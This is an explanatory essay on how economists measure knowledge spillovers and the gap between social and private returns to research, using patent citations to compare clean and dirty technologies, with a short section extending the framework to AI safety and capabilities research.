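# Measuring knowledge spillovers from clean and dirty technologies, and applying the methods to AI safety research

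## What a knowledge spillover is and why its size matters

A knowledge spillover is a benefit that other people get from a piece of research without paying whoever did it. A rival may copy a design, or an engineer in an unrelated industry may read a patent and borrow the method. Economists have studied spillovers for decades because spillovers give private companies a reason to do too little research. A company weighs a project's cost against its own profit, not against everyone's gains, so it turns down some projects that would benefit society more than they cost. Governments fund universities and give tax breaks for research partly for this reason.

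Some kinds of research may spill over more than others, and this matters when a government favours one technology over another. Carbon taxes and green subsidies, for example, steer inventors away from petrol engines and coal plants and towards electric cars and solar panels. The switch brings an economic gain on top of the cleaner air if other inventors learn more from work on electric cars than from work on petrol engines, and an economic loss if they learn less. Economists have used patent records to find out which is true. The same question arises in artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers can try to make systems more capable or less likely to cause harm.

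### Why inventors keep only part of the value

Suppose that copying a page by hand costs a dollar and that a new photocopier does it for 20 cents (both figures are invented). The inventor has to charge less than a dollar, or offices will keep copying by hand. At 40 cents a page, the inventor makes 20 cents and the office saves 60. Once other manufacturers start selling copiers, the price falls towards 20 cents, and the office gets nearly all of the 80-cent saving.

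Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, models this pattern. An invention lowers the cost of making something, and the inventor at first keeps a share of the saving. That share shrinks every year as patents expire, rivals imitate the product or design around it, better products arrive, and the advantage of being first fades. He estimates that American innovators captured about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, counting only profits above a normal return on investment.

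The share of value that innovators keep differs between industries. Nordhaus writes that drug companies appear to keep a substantial part of a new product's value while the patent lasts. In farming, productivity has grown very rapidly without high profits for farmers or equipment makers. The value of information is especially hard to capture because information costs a lot to produce and very little to reproduce. Imitating the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* once took a staff of scholars and editors and a major publishing effort, but by 2004 readers could find encyclopaedias online for free.

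### Private and social returns

The private return on research is the yearly gain to the funder per unit of money spent. The social return is the same measure for everyone, including the funder. Spillovers raise the social return above the private return.

Another effect, which economists call business stealing, works in the opposite direction. Part of an innovator's profit may be matched by an equal loss to a competitor, so the innovator gains but society doesn't. Both effects can easily affect the same company. In the slides *Knowledge spillovers from clean technologies*, Dechezleprêtre, Martin and Mohnen illustrate a spillover with Apple and Samsung, where research at one phone maker also benefits the other. But if Apple uses the same research to make a better phone and wins over Samsung's customers, Samsung also loses profit.

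Because of business stealing, underinvestment is not certain. Companies competing for the same customers could spend more on research than the results are worth to society. In *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen separated spillovers from business stealing in data on American firms. They found that the spillover effect is larger, with gross social returns at least twice the private returns.

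Research can also change how much damage people suffer from a technology, whether or not they buy or sell it. Putting these effects together gives an accounting identity:

**social return = private return + knowledge spillovers − rivals' lost profits + harm avoided**

The last term is negative where research adds harm, as it would if an invention made coal power cheaper and utilities burned more coal.

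To illustrate the identity, suppose a company spends $100 on research into electric motors and earns $20 a year from it, $5 of which is profit taken from competing manufacturers. Other companies learn from the research, and they and their customers gain $25 a year as a result. The cleaner motors also prevent $10 a year of pollution damage. The social return is 20 + 25 − 5 + 10 = $50 a year, or 50%, while the private return is 20%. If the company had instead spent the $100 on an engine that added $10 a year of pollution damage, with everything else unchanged, the social return would have been 30% and the private return would still have been 20%.

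The spillover term in this identity includes what the office saves by using the photocopier, beyond the machine's price, and whatever other inventors learn from the machine. The whole term is hard to measure. Most work on clean and dirty technologies measures the learning, because inventors leave a written record of it in their patents.

### Following knowledge through patents

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. In exchange, the inventor has to publish how the invention works. The patent also cites relevant earlier patents, partly so that the patent office can judge what is new. A patent's backward citations are those it makes to earlier patents, and its forward citations are those it receives from later ones. An invention with many forward citations has probably been useful to many other inventors.

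*Knowledge spillovers from clean and dirty technologies* (Dechezleprêtre, Martin and Mohnen, 2017) gives an example that starts with cars and ends with medical equipment. The last patent in the chain is General Electric's *X-ray apparatus*, which covers a battery-powered X-ray machine. Each time the machine fires a pulse of about 100 kilovolts, it draws a surge of current. These surges shorten the battery's life and affect the size of battery the machine needs. To keep the current down, General Electric uses a converter with a control circuit that measures the current, compares it with a set limit and adjusts the supply.

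The X-ray patent cites Ford's *Battery current limiter for a high voltage battery pack*, a 2004 patent on hybrid cars. To solve a similar problem, Ford's device monitors and reduces the current from the car's battery, and also cuts the torque that the car's controls demand from the electric motor. Ford's patent in turn cites a 2000 patent on a vehicle that combines an internal combustion engine with an electric motor, and Dechezleprêtre and his co-authors count that earlier patent as clean transport. So an idea from clean transport appears to have reached a medical device in two steps.

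Carmakers and makers of X-ray machines do not compete for customers, so there is no business stealing here. A citation also does not oblige the citing company to pay the cited one. Google Patents lists *Battery current limiter for a high voltage battery pack* as expired, and if that is right, anyone may use Ford's design for free. The chain is only suggestive evidence of learning, because patent examiners add many citations themselves and General Electric's engineers could have developed their converter without reading Ford's patent.

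Companies often patent the same invention in several countries. For example, General Electric applied for a French patent on the X-ray machine in July 2007 and for an American one a year later. Economists group all the patents that cover one invention into a patent family and count the family once, so that an invention patented in ten countries isn't counted as ten inventions.

Citations miss much of what inventors learn from each other. Many inventions are never patented, and Dechezleprêtre and colleagues note that knowledge also travels when skilled workers change jobs, when suppliers talk to customers and when people meet at conferences and trade fairs. They think it reasonable to assume that spillovers inside and outside the patent system rise and fall together. This assumption matters more when comparing two fields than when studying one. If engineers in one field patent little and talk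 a lot, a citation count will make their spillovers look smaller than they are.

### Why direction matters as well as amount

A society can do too little research overall, or the wrong mix of research, and spillovers affect these two problems differently.

Suppose investors divide a fixed research budget between clean and dirty technologies. If the next dollar would earn them more in clean research, they spend it there. As they use up the best clean projects, the return on the next one falls. They stop when the last dollar earns them the same in both fields, say 10 cents a year (this number is also invented).

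Now a government pushes one dollar from dirty research to clean. The investors lose 10 cents in one field and gain 10 cents in the other, so they are no worse off. Any effect on society as a whole has to come from the external return, meaning everything in the identity apart from the private return. Write *p* for the private return on the last dollar and *e* for the external return, with *c* for clean and *d* for dirty:

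change in welfare = (*p*<sub>c</sub> + *e*<sub>c</sub>) − (*p*<sub>d</sub> + *e*<sub>d</sub>) = *e*<sub>c</sub> − *e*<sub>d</sub>, when *p*<sub>c</sub> = *p*<sub>d</sub>

If the external return is 15 cents in clean research and 9 cents in dirty research, moving the dollar from dirty to clean raises welfare by 6 cents a year. If it is 15 cents in both, moving the dollar does not change welfare. Both fields might still be badly underfunded, which would be a good reason to fund more research of either kind but not to favour one over the other.

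The gain shrinks as more money moves, because investors pass up good dirty projects to fund weaker clean ones. The slides by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues show the lost profit as a growing area. Suppose the private return on the last dollar has dropped to 8 cents in clean research and risen to 14 cents in dirty research, with external returns unchanged. The total return is then 23 cents in each field, and moving more money to clean research would make society poorer.

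This reasoning applies to the popular claim that green policies can boost productivity and create growth and jobs, which the slides quote from Angel Gurría, then Secretary-General of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Dechezleprêtre and colleagues argue that, in the short run, a shift towards clean research can have that effect only if the clean research creates larger spillovers than the dirty research it replaces. Even then, growth is not assured, because the extra spillovers have to exceed the policy's own costs.

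Real investors will not match the model exactly, because they misjudge projects and many already receive public money. OECD countries spent over 3 billion euros on research support for renewable energy in 2011. These subsidies draw investors into clean projects they would otherwise have refused, so the private return before subsidy is already lower in clean research than in dirty research. Moving more money from dirty to clean research therefore reduces private returns, and the difference in external returns has to make up for that loss. The benefit also depends on where the money comes from, since taking it from computing, which may have large spillovers of its own, could do less good than taking it from coal technology.

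### Knowledge and pollution are separate benefits

Clean research has two external effects. Other inventors learn from it, and the products that come out of it reduce pollution. In the identity, the learning counts as a knowledge spillover and the reduced pollution counts as harm avoided.

Citation counts measure only how much later inventors learn from an invention. A solar panel that no later patent cites could still replace a great deal of coal power. When Dechezleprêtre and colleagues report that clean inventions receive 43% more citations than dirty ones, their claim is therefore about knowledge, and it would hold even if climate change were not a problem. They say the same argument would justify extra support for other new fields, such as nanotechnology or information technology. Nor would a finding of smaller clean spillovers rule out funding clean research, because the benefit from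 lower pollution might be large enough to justify it.

Economists usually recommend a separate policy for each effect. A carbon tax makes polluters pay for the damage they do, and a research subsidy rewards inventors for what others learn from them. A carbon tax also makes customers willing to pay more for equipment that cuts their emissions, so the inventor's profit includes some of the value of avoided pollution. Anyone adding up an invention's benefits must count that part only once.

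### AI safety research and AI capabilities research

AI safety research is research meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes testing whether a system will help someone build a weapon, looking inside a system to work out why it behaves as it does, and designing controls that keep it from acting outside its instructions. AI capabilities research is research meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. It includes developing better training methods and designs that need less computing power.

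They are harder to tell apart than a wind turbine and a coal boiler. For instance, developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which can make a chatbot both less likely to give dangerous advice and a better product. Another difference is that AI researchers publish much of their work as papers, so anyone tracing the spread of ideas has to look at citations between papers as well as patents.

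The accounting identity applies to both AI safety and capabilities research. An AI company earns a private return on its research, competitors learn from what it publishes, and some of its new customers come from those competitors. The harm term, which measures harm avoided, should be positive for safety research that works. For capabilities research it could be negative if more powerful systems do more damage, though they might also help people prevent other harms. Citations provide some evidence about the knowledge term for both kinds of research, but very little about harm avoided, which is the main reason for doing safety research.

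## Estimating the gap between social and private returns to research

Economists have measured the returns to research by adding up the costs and benefits of particular inventions, comparing companies over time, working back from the growth of the whole economy, and tracing public research funding. Most estimates put the social return well above what companies earn for themselves. The estimates vary widely, though, and much of the variation comes from differences in what each method counts.

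### Case studies of inventions

In a case study, an economist compares what everyone spent on developing a technology with what its users gained. Griliches (1958) did this for hybrid corn in the United States. He compared several decades of research spending with the value of the extra corn, minus the cost of the extra inputs that farmers needed to grow it. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, put his central estimate at $7 of benefit for each dollar of research. They also report a median social return of 71% a year across 37 industrial innovations studied by Mansfield and colleagues (1977) and by Tewksbury, Crandall and Crane (1980).

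Economists rarely write case studies of failures, so these figures leave out money spent on failed research. They also leave out inventions like electricity, which have too many uses to count and may have the largest returns. Case studies could therefore overstate or understate the returns to research in general.

### Comparing companies

Data that follow many companies for many years include companies whose research failed as well as those whose research succeeded. They also show whether a company does better after other companies spend more on research. It is hard to decide which other companies to count. Jaffe (1986) gave more weight to companies that patent in the same technology classes. But as he pointed out, these companies may also be competitors, so he could observe only the combined effect of spillovers and business stealing.

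Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated the two effects by using patents to measure how close companies were in technology and sales to measure how close they were in product markets. The economist Heidi Williams illustrates the idea in lecture slides from 2022. IBM, Apple, Motorola and Intel all patented in similar technologies. IBM and Apple competed in personal computers, and Intel and Motorola competed in semiconductors, but the two pairs competed little with each other. So if Intel spends more on research, Apple can learn from it with little risk of losing customers, whereas if IBM spends more, Apple may both learn something and lose customers. With enough companies in both positions, an economist can estimate each effect separately.

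Similar technologies serve the same market less often than one might expect. Heidi Williams, for example, mentions a patent subclass for dispensing solids that covered both toothpaste tubes and manure spreaders.

To measure closeness in technology, Bloom and his co-authors look at how each company's patents spread over 426 technology classes. For companies A and B:

**closeness = sum of (A's share × B's share) ÷ √(sum of A's squared shares × sum of B's squared shares)**

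Suppose A has half its patents in batteries and half in motors, while B has all its patents in batteries. Their closeness is 0.5 ÷ √(0.5 × 1), or about 0.71. Closeness ranges from 0 for companies with no patent classes in common to 1 for companies whose patents are split across classes in the same proportions. If B has built up $100 million of research, it adds $71 million to the pool of research that A can learn from. A's technology pool is the sum of these contributions from all other companies. The same formula gives A's rival pool, using sales in different industries instead of patents.

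In *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) repeated the exercise with more companies and 15 more years of data. A company's market value relative to its capital is about 3% higher when its technology pool is 10% larger, and nearly 1% lower when its rival pool is 10% larger. The technology pool also raises productivity, meaning how much a company sells for a given amount of labour and equipment. The rival pool has no clear effect on productivity, as expected, because business stealing does not make production less efficient.

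Payments for technology do not distort the market-value results much. If a company pays a neighbour the full value of what it learns, investors subtract the payment, and the company is worth no more than before. Any remaining gain in value is a benefit the company did not pay for.

### Using tax changes to identify cause

Companies in the same field may do well at the same time for reasons other than learning from each other. If demand for batteries jumps, every battery maker sells more and probably spends more on research too. An economist could easily mistake the effect of higher demand for a spillover.

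To deal with this, Bloom and his co-authors used changes in tax. The American federal government and many states give companies a tax credit for research, and the credits have changed at different times. How much a company benefits depends partly on which states its inventors work in, which patents record, and partly on federal rules that take the company's history into account. Lucking and colleagues calculate the tax part of the cost of research as:

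**(1 − credit rate − tax rate) ÷ (1 − tax rate)**

With a hypothetical tax rate of 35% and no credit, this ratio equals 1. A hypothetical 10% credit lowers it to 0.55 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.85, so research costs the company 15% less. Suppose a state introduces such a credit and its battery makers do more research. If a company elsewhere that uses similar technology then does better, it is more likely to have learned from that research than to have benefited from a jump in demand for batteries.

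When Lucking and colleagues rely on tax changes in this way, the effect of the technology pool on market value falls by two-thirds. They suggest that booms may have inflated the original figure. The pool's effect on productivity does not fall, and neither does the damage that rivals do to market value. These are the two spillover estimates used to calculate returns, so the test casts less doubt on that calculation than on the pool's effect on market value.

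Tax changes are an imperfect experiment. Heidi Williams asks whether it is a problem that companies near each other face similar tax changes. These companies also share a local economy, so a new credit that coincided with a local boom could still mislead researchers. Williams finds it "pretty surprising" that research tax credits work in this setting at all.

### From company data to a social and a private return

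Bloom and his co-authors turn their estimates into returns with two formulas:

**social return = (output ÷ research stock) × (own effect + spillover effect)**

**private return = (output ÷ research stock) × (own effect + ½ × rivalry effect)**

A company's research stock is the research it has built up over the years. The own effect is the percentage rise in a company's output when its research stock grows by 1%. The spillover effect is the percentage rise in its output when its technology pool grows by 1%. The rivalry effect is the percentage fall in its market value when its rival pool grows by 1%. The one-half reflects an assumption that half of the lost value comes from selling less and half from having to charge less.

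In the updated data, the median company has $2.345 of output for each dollar of research stock. The own effect is 0.015, the spillover effect 0.231 and the rivalry effect 0.086. The returns are therefore:

- social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7% a year
- private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6% a year

The rivalry effect enters the private return because the formulas treat all companies as alike, so a company's own research takes as much from its rivals as their research takes from it. On these figures, about 10 of the 13.6 percentage points of private return are output taken from competitors, and only 3.5 come from the company becoming more productive. The social return of 57.7 is the private return of 13.6 plus about 54.2 from knowledge spillovers, minus 10.1 for rivals' losses. It doesn't include avoided harm, which the data don't measure.

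Putting the tax-based estimates into the same formulas would give a social return of about 70% and a private return of about 13%, so the gap is large with either set of estimates.

The original 2013 estimates were 55.0% for the social return and 20.7% for the private return, a ratio of a little under 3. The updated ratio is a little over 4. In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, a working-paper version of the 2019 article, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) interpreted this as some increase in the gap between social and private returns. The social return had hardly changed, but the private return was lower because the own effect had dropped from 0.043 to 0.015.

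The rise from 3 to 4 probably comes from a change in the sample rather than in American research. The new sample has 1,985 companies instead of 705, and many of the additions are small or medium-sized. When Lucking and colleagues let their estimates vary over time and combine them with national figures for research and output, the social return falls from 64% in 1985 to 61% in 2015 and the private return rises from 15% to 18%, so the ratio falls slightly. The one period that stands out is 1995 to 2004, when the effect of the technology pool on market value was about 48% larger than in the late 1980s. They attribute this to investors' enthusiasm for research-heavy companies during the dot-com boom.

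Business stealing also varies between industries. Among the high-tech industries that Bloom and his co-authors examined, it was strongest in pharmaceuticals. A likely reason is that drug companies develop "me-too" drugs, which resemble existing drugs and compete for the same patients.

The method's main weakness is the number of assumptions in its final step. The simple formulas assume that every company has the same sales, the same research stock and the same links to other companies, and that the estimated effects are causal. The results also depend on how closeness is defined. The basic measure allows no learning between different technology classes, so a battery maker is assumed to learn nothing from work on motors unless it also patents in that class. When Lucking and colleagues used a measure that treats two classes as close if the same companies often patent in both, the estimated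 effects of both pools on market value were about 60% larger.

The social return measured here leaves out some of what consumers gain. It also largely misses benefits that arrive decades later or in distant fields, such as those from basic science. To estimate these, economists have studied the growth of the whole economy.

### What growth models add

Long before the 2013 study, economists estimated returns to research by checking whether productivity grew faster in industries that spent a larger share of their output on it. If an extra 1% of output spent on research goes with 0.3 percentage points more productivity growth a year, the estimated return is 30%. Jones and Williams (1997) reviewed these estimates in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*. The average was about 28% when the studies counted only the industry's own research, and nearly 100% when they also counted research behind the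 goods it buys from other industries.

These comparisons treat research like a machine that a company buys to increase its output. But one discovery can make the next one easier, or use up an easy idea and leave only harder ones. Teams may duplicate each other's work, and a new product may do little more than replace an old one. Any of these effects could make the estimates wrong, and some would make them overstate the returns to research.

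Jones and Williams asked what society would gain if it spent one more unit on research this year, then cut research next year by just enough to bring the stock of knowledge back to where it would have been. The gain is the extra output from having the knowledge early, plus the research money saved next year. They compared an idea to an asset that society buys, holds for a year and sells. The extra output is part of the dividend, and a change in the cost of discovering ideas is a capital gain or loss.

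For an economy growing at a steady rate, they find:

**true social return = industry estimate + (1 − λ) × growth rate of output**

Here λ (lambda) measures duplication. It is 1 if doubling research produces twice as many new ideas, and 0.5 if doubling research produces only about 41% more because teams duplicate each other's work. When λ is between 0 and 1, the added term is never negative, so the industry estimate is a lower bound. The estimate is also quite close to the true figure. If output grows at 3% a year and λ is 0.5, an estimate of 30% becomes 31.5%.

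The correction is small because two large omissions from the industry estimate cancel out exactly in the model. If today's ideas help tomorrow's researchers, the estimate leaves out that benefit. But the same help means that next year's researchers could have found today's idea with less effort, so society gains less by already having it. The remaining correction comes from crowding. As the economy grows, research grows with it, duplication gets worse and each new idea takes more effort to find, so society benefits from having found one early.

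Jones and Williams also show that monopoly prices and the replacement of old products need no separate correction, because they affect how much companies spend on research but not what society gains from a given amount of spending.

The estimate is a lower bound if the industry comparison has no other faults, as Jones and Williams assume. But if booms raise research and productivity together, the true return could be lower than the estimate.

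### From a return to a level of spending

A high return shows that society should spend more on research, but not how much more. To answer that, one has to know how quickly the return falls as spending rises. In the model, the industry estimate of the return halves each time the share of output spent on research doubles. Society should keep spending more until the return on research is no better than the return on other investments. Jones and Williams use 7% a year for those, the average real return on the American stock market over about a century. This gives:

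**optimal spending ÷ actual spending = industry estimate ÷ (7% − (1 − λ) × growth rate of output)**

If λ is 1, an estimated return of 28% gives 28 ÷ 7 = 4, so society should spend four times as much on research as it does. Duplication makes the ratio larger. With λ at 0.5 and growth of 3%, it is 28 ÷ 5.5, or about 5. The ratio rises because the 28% already reflects the waste from duplication, and the remaining effect is to make ideas more expensive later, which is a reason to find them sooner. Jones and Williams therefore describe four as conservative.

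Quadrupling research spending would raise it from, for example, 2% of an economy's output to 8%, and the industry estimates provide little evidence about returns so far from current levels. The model relies on an assumption about how the return falls over that whole range. Jones and Williams also limit their argument to applied research by profit-making companies, so it does not show that governments should quadruple their spending on basic science.

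### A calculation for the whole economy

In the working paper that became their 2022 chapter, Jones and Summers (2020) use a thought experiment instead of statistical comparisons between companies or industries. They imagine that Americans stop all research for one year and then resume the same projects, so every later advance arrives a year late.

The country would save a year's research spending, about 2.7% of gross domestic product (GDP). Income per person normally grows by about 1.8% a year, so people would be 1.8% poorer in every later year than they would have been. To compare a single saving with a permanent loss, Jones and Summers use a discount rate, which is the rate at which a benefit loses value for each year that people have to wait for it. At 5%:

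**benefit per dollar = (growth rate ÷ discount rate) ÷ research share of GDP = (0.018 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.027 = $13.3**

As a yearly return, this is 0.018 ÷ 0.027, or 67%. The dollar figure depends heavily on the discount rate. It is $19.0 at the British government's rate of 3.5% and $9.5 at the American government's rate of 7%.

The calculation avoids several problems. The spending total includes failed projects and duplicated work, and business stealing cancels out in national income. The calculation also includes both the spending on basic research and its benefits, however long they take to arrive and wherever they occur. But the simple version attributes all growth to research and assumes that the benefits arrive immediately, and both assumptions overstate the return.

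Jones and Summers correct for delay by assuming a lag of three years for product development, six for applied research and 20 for basic research. Weighted by American spending on each, the average delay is 6.5 years, which lowers the benefit from $13.3 to $9.6 per dollar. An average delay of 20 years, which they consider extremely cautious, lowers it to $4.9. The yearly return falls proportionally more, from 67% to 20% with the 6.5-year delay and to 11% with the 20-year delay.

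Investment in equipment matters about as much. A better microchip is useless until someone builds a factory to make it, so part of the growth is due to the factory. Net private investment in the United States has averaged 4.0% of GDP since 1960. Counting it as a cost of innovation raises the total cost from 2.7% to 6.7% of GDP and lowers the benefit to $5.3 per dollar. A broader measure, which covers all the investment needed to keep raising capital per person, lowers the benefit to $4.0. Adding venture capital makes little difference, because it has averaged less than 0.3% of GDP.

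Other corrections raise the estimate. Official statistics tend to overstate inflation, partly because they miss improvements in products, and so they understate real growth. If inflation is overstated by 1.1 percentage points a year, the uncorrected $13.3 becomes $21.5. GDP also leaves out most of the value of living longer, which is a main aim of medical research.

Jones and Summers write that it is difficult to find an average return below $4 per $1 spent, even with very conservative assumptions, but one of their own examples suggests that it could be lower. Productivity at the Horndal ironworks in Sweden rose without any formal investment, apparently because workers got better at their jobs. If half of all growth happened this way, the $4 return would fall to $2.

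A bigger limitation for policy is that $13.3 is an average over all research, while a government deciding whether to spend more needs to know the return on the next dollar. In the published chapter, Jones and Summers use growth models to estimate that the next dollar returns between $3.7 and $11.4 before any correction for delay or equipment, depending on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. The lowest figure applies if doubling research effort would produce only 17% more innovation. They find no clear evidence on which value is right.

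### Following public money

Public grants can provide better evidence of causation when something close to chance decides who gets more money. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, studied grants from the US Department of Energy to small companies. Some states add their own money to these federal grants, so two companies with similar projects can receive different amounts because of where they are based. If the winners in one technology happen to be in states that add money, that technology gets extra funding for reasons that have little to do with how promising it is.

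Myers and Lanahan used these differences to estimate how many extra patents the grants produced, both among the companies that received them and among everyone else. They estimate that for each patent a recipient produces, other inventors produce about three more. About 60% of the spillovers stay in the United States, and many appear in technologies quite different from those the grants were meant to support. The method does not rely on citations, so it can detect learning that patents don't cite.

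Three outside patents for each recipient patent does not mean a return of 300%, though. Patents vary enormously in value, and many are worth very little. The other inventors also paid for their own research, which offsets some of the gain from their patents.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied federal research budgets instead of individual grants. They searched the history of major budget changes at five agencies since the Second World War for changes that were not a response to the state of the economy. After non-defence research budgets rose, innovation increased, and business productivity was higher in the long run. They estimated a return of 150% to 300% a year. The range is wide partly because there have been few large budget changes to study, and because the benefits take years to appear, during which other events can affect productivity.

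### Why the figures are not interchangeable

| Method | Population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Case study (Griliches) | Hybrid corn in the United States | $7 of benefit per dollar |
| Case studies (Mansfield and colleagues; Tewksbury and colleagues) | 37 industrial innovations | Median social return of 71% a year |
| Company comparison (Bloom and colleagues) | 705 listed American companies | Social return 55.0%, private return 20.7% |
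| Updated company comparison (Lucking and colleagues) | 1,985 listed American companies | Social return 57.7%, private return 13.6% |
| Industry estimates with a growth model (Jones and Williams) | Applied research by companies | Social return of at least 28–30%; optimal spending at least 4 times actual |
| Whole-economy calculation (Jones and Summers) | All research in the United States | $13.3 per dollar; $4.0–5.3 after counting investment in equipment |
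| Grants with state top-ups (Myers and Lanahan) | Small companies with Department of Energy grants | About 3 outside patents per recipient patent |
| Changes in federal budgets (Fieldhouse and Mertens) | Non-defence government research | Return of 150–300% a year |

Lucking and colleagues estimate that society gains about four times as much from a dollar of research as the company that spends it, while Jones and Williams estimate that society should spend at least four times as much on research as it does. These figures are not interchangeable, because if returns fall steeply as spending rises, even a large gap between social and private returns might justify only a small increase in spending.

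Figures can also be hard to compare even when they are in the same units. The 67% a year from the whole-economy calculation is close to the 57.7% from the company data, but it assumes that the benefits of research arrive immediately, and it falls to 20% with the 6.5-year delay. The company figure also measures the effect of a little more research on the output of listed companies, while the whole-economy figure is an average over all American research spending, including that of universities and government laboratories. The very high return from federal budgets applies to government research and is weak evidence about the return to a carmaker's research.

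None of these results shows whether clean research has larger spillovers than dirty research. The whole-economy calculation uses a single growth rate, which can't be divided between solar panels and coal plants. The company comparisons use each company's total research spending, so they don't separate a carmaker's work on petrol engines from its work on electric ones. They also treat every dollar in the technology pool as equally easy to learn from, whatever the technology. Lucking and colleagues split their sample no further than manufacturers and other companies. They find that spillovers to productivity are about 35% larger among manufacturers, but the evidence for that difference is weak. Myers and Lanahan's estimate of three patents is an average across the technologies that the Department of Energy supports.

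To compare the spillovers from clean and dirty research, economists need evidence about individual inventions, such as patents. Applying the four-to-one ratio to both kinds of research would assume that their spillovers are equal, which is what the comparison is meant to test.

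## Sorting patents into clean and dirty and deciding which citations count

Economists comparing clean and dirty patents first have to decide which inventions are clean and which citations show that somebody learned from the cited patent. To identify clean inventions, they can use the technology codes that patent offices give each patent.

For their 2017 paper, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues started with a European Patent Office (EPO) database of nearly 70 million documents from 107 patent offices. They kept only inventions in transport and electricity generation. Cars and power generation accounted for about 40% of global carbon emissions, and clean and dirty technologies are fairly easy to tell apart in both.

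### Sorting by technology code

Technology codes help examiners search for earlier inventions. In the International Patent Classification, for example, F03D covers wind motors and F02P covers ignition in petrol engines. Most codes describe how a device works rather than whether it reduces emissions, so climate technologies are spread across many parts of the system.

The EPO and the OECD developed a separate scheme to bring them together, with advice from outside experts, including some from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. When Dechezleprêtre and his co-authors used the scheme, it had about 1,000 entries and covered nearly 1.5 million documents. Its codes now start with Y02, and those for energy start with Y02E. *The rise of science in low-carbon energy technologies* (Hötte, Pichler and Lafond, 2020) describes the Y02E codes as extra tags that examiners attach to a patent.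 A patent on a solar cell therefore keeps its ordinary codes and also gets a solar power tag.

Dechezleprêtre and his co-authors combined these tags with ordinary codes to form three groups:

| Sector | Clean | Grey | Other dirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 74,877 inventions, including electric and hybrid drives, regenerative braking and fuel cells | 133,083 inventions, including fuel injection and electronic control of the fuel mixture | 212,193 inventions, including pistons, cylinders, starters and ignition |
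| Electricity | 103,659 inventions, including wind, solar, geothermal, tidal and nuclear power | 19,827 inventions, including combined heat and power, efficient gas plants and non-fossil fuels | 627,590 inventions, including steam generation, gas turbines, furnaces and heat exchangers |
| Total | 178,536 | 152,910 | 839,783 |

Some of these choices are debatable. Hybrid cars count as clean although they burn petrol, and nuclear power counts as clean while biofuels count as grey.

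Some of the codes are also broad. The dirty electricity group includes all furnaces, kilns, ovens and retorts, as well as "heat exchange in general", so it probably contains many inventions that have little to do with power stations. The clean transport group includes a code for electric circuits in vehicles, which could cover circuits in an ordinary petrol car. The broad codes matter most in electricity, which supplies three-quarters of the dirty inventions. If inventors rarely cite patents on kilns, for instance, solar panels will look better against the dirty group than they would against coal plants alone.

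Patent offices also tag some patents wrongly. Hötte and colleagues checked the oldest American energy patents by hand and found that most had the right tags, but some milk churns had a hydropower tag, probably because of their rotating paddles, and an 1830s method for making forks and knives had a nuclear tag. Errors in patents this old don't affect a sample that starts in 1950. But patent offices continually reclassify old patents as technology changes, so anyone who repeated the sorting today would get somewhat different groups.

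The groups changed between the 2013 and 2017 versions of the same study. In 2013, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also compared biofuels with petrol and LEDs with incandescent bulbs. They found 61,605 LED inventions but only 209 incandescent ones, which is a weak basis for a comparison. They counted only 1,414 grey inventions in energy in 2013, and 19,827 in electricity in 2017. Part of the increase may come from biofuels, which they moved from clean to grey. The average gap between clean and dirty inventions was 43% in both versions, so it doesn't seem to depend much on these changes.

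### Merging patents into families and choosing the years

After sorting the patents, Dechezleprêtre and his co-authors merged those covering the same invention into families and counted citations by family. A family is clean if at least one of its patents is clean. If a carmaker patents a hybrid drive in Japan and the United States, and only the American patent has a hybrid code, the invention still counts as clean. Because this rule settles every conflict between offices in favor of clean, the clean group may include some inventions that are only partly clean.

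The sample covers inventions from 1950 to 2005. The researchers stopped there so that every invention had at least five years to collect citations, since most arrive within that time. Older inventions have still had longer to be cited, and dirty patents are older on average, at 27 years against 22 for clean ones. The main comparison therefore uses inventions from the same year. The sample also leaves out two decades of later work on batteries and solar panels, so the results may not describe clean research today.

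The final sample has about 1.17 million inventions and 3 million citations to them. Of these inventions, 56% have no citations.

### How the boundary changes the answer

Grey inventions are the hardest to classify. A better fuel injector, for example, makes a petrol car pollute less but is still part of a petrol car. Dechezleprêtre and his co-authors count grey inventions as dirty in their main comparison, then compare clean, grey and dirty inventions separately. They read the coefficients below as approximate percentages, so 0.191 means that clean inventions receive about 19% more citations than similar grey ones.

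| Comparison | Both sectors | Transport | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean against grey and other dirty | 0.430 | 0.347 | 0.488 |
| Clean against grey | 0.191 | 0.118 | 0.188 |
| Grey against other dirty | 0.307 | 0.304 | 0.262 |
| Clean against other dirty | 0.502 | 0.481 | 0.499 |

Clean inventions receive the most citations in both sectors, followed by grey inventions and then other dirty ones. The estimates are also consistent, since the gaps between neighbouring groups, 0.191 and 0.307, add up to 0.498, very close to the measured gap of 0.502 between clean and other dirty inventions. The order alone doesn't show that being clean attracts citations, because clean technologies are also newer.

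In the main comparison, the clean advantage looks much larger in electricity (0.488) than in transport (0.347). Most of that difference comes from grey inventions, which make up 39% of the inventions that clean transport is compared with, but only 3% in electricity. Without them, the two sectors are nearly equal, at 0.499 and 0.481.

Counting grey inventions as clean would have made the overall gap roughly 0.42, judging from the coefficients and the size of each group, so the boundary has little effect on the overall average. It matters much more to a government that wants to know what a particular policy will do. The relevant gap is 0.118 if a subsidy leads a carmaker to move engineers from fuel injection to electric motors, but 0.481, about four times as large, if the engineers were working on pistons.

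### Why patents contain citations

A citation may not show that anyone used the knowledge in the earlier patent, because patents contain citations for legal reasons. In the United States, everyone involved in a patent application has to tell the patent office about any earlier work they know to be relevant, and hiding it can make the patent unenforceable. The EPO imposes no such duty. It asks applicants to describe the background they know of, and its examiners add most of the citations.

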